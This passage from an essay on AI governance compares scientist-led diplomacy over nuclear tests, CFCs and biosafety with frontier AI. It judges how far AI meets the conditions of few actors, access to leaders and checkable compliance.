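Four cases are too few to establish that checking made the difference. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover at most four of them. The ratings are also judgements made with knowledge of the outcomes. Someone who counted the secret police as a means of checking Soviet scientists, for instance, would fill in the table differently.

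The cases can't provide a success rate either, because people still discuss them for being unusual. Three successes out of four does not mean that scientists persuade reluctant governments and companies three-quarters of the time. Rani defends choosing a famous case by arguing that if a few great successes account for most of the good that unofficial dialogues do, it is worth knowing how large such a success can be. To find out how often they occur, researchers would need a list of all major dialogues, including the forgotten ones, as one reader of her study suggested.

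### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Testers can count some harms from AI, such as dangerous answers, but they can only reason about the chance of a future catastrophe, as people once did about missile defences. The attack on Hugging Face is probably the closest AI equivalent to the ozone hole so far. It was sudden and alarming, and investigators could examine what had happened. But people could measure the ozone hole every year, whereas nobody can tell from one incident whether the danger is growing.

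Developers have substitutes for some bad practices, but not for the most contested one, training more capable models. Inoculation prompting lets a developer keep using imperfect training data, much as containment let biologists continue their experiments. But a developer told to train a less capable model has no equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals, which customers had to buy once CFCs were gone. Still, regulation would hurt some developers less than others. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain from a rule, and a developer with a strong safety team might gain from one that its rivals found hard to meet. Karpf may be right to suspect that Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests, but DuPont's self-interest did not make phasing out CFCs a mistake.

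AI mostly meets the condition of having few actors, because a handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable models. This advantage may not last long, because models with published weights are not far behind and anyone can copy them. Substitutes for CFCs, by contrast, required chemical plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Academics have fairly good access to AI companies through former students, joint papers and the staff who read their work. Their access to governments is less certain. In the Soviet Union, respected scientists could reach the top leaders, who could then impose a decision. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that when the system opened up after 1989, outside experts became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them carried out. American scientists have always had to compete with other groups for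 the government's attention. An AI developer with a powerful chief executive may resemble the Soviet system before it opened up, in which persuading one person could be enough.

Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access that Soviet scientists had. He also points out that Chinese and American scientists meet far more often than Soviet and American ones did, which makes each contact less special. A conversation at the International Dialogues on AI Safety may therefore add less than one at Pugwash in 1964, when the participants had few other chances to talk.

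AI is furthest from meeting the condition that compliance can be checked. Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted embedded evaluators, but only voluntarily. No public funder can threaten to cut off a frontier developer's money, as the NIH could with Cline, because investors and customers fund the developers. Countries are even less able to check on each other, because satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which model is training inside it.

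Scientists have sometimes developed methods for checking compliance themselves. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, ran a joint project on using seismic measurements to verify limits on nuclear tests. Evangelista counts restraints on testing and the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the wider movement's full or partial successes. The corresponding work in AI is the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues judged relatively safe for rivals to share. This work is at an earlier stage because AI researchers still have to invent their tools, whereas seismologists already had instruments that could detect an underground explosion from a distance.
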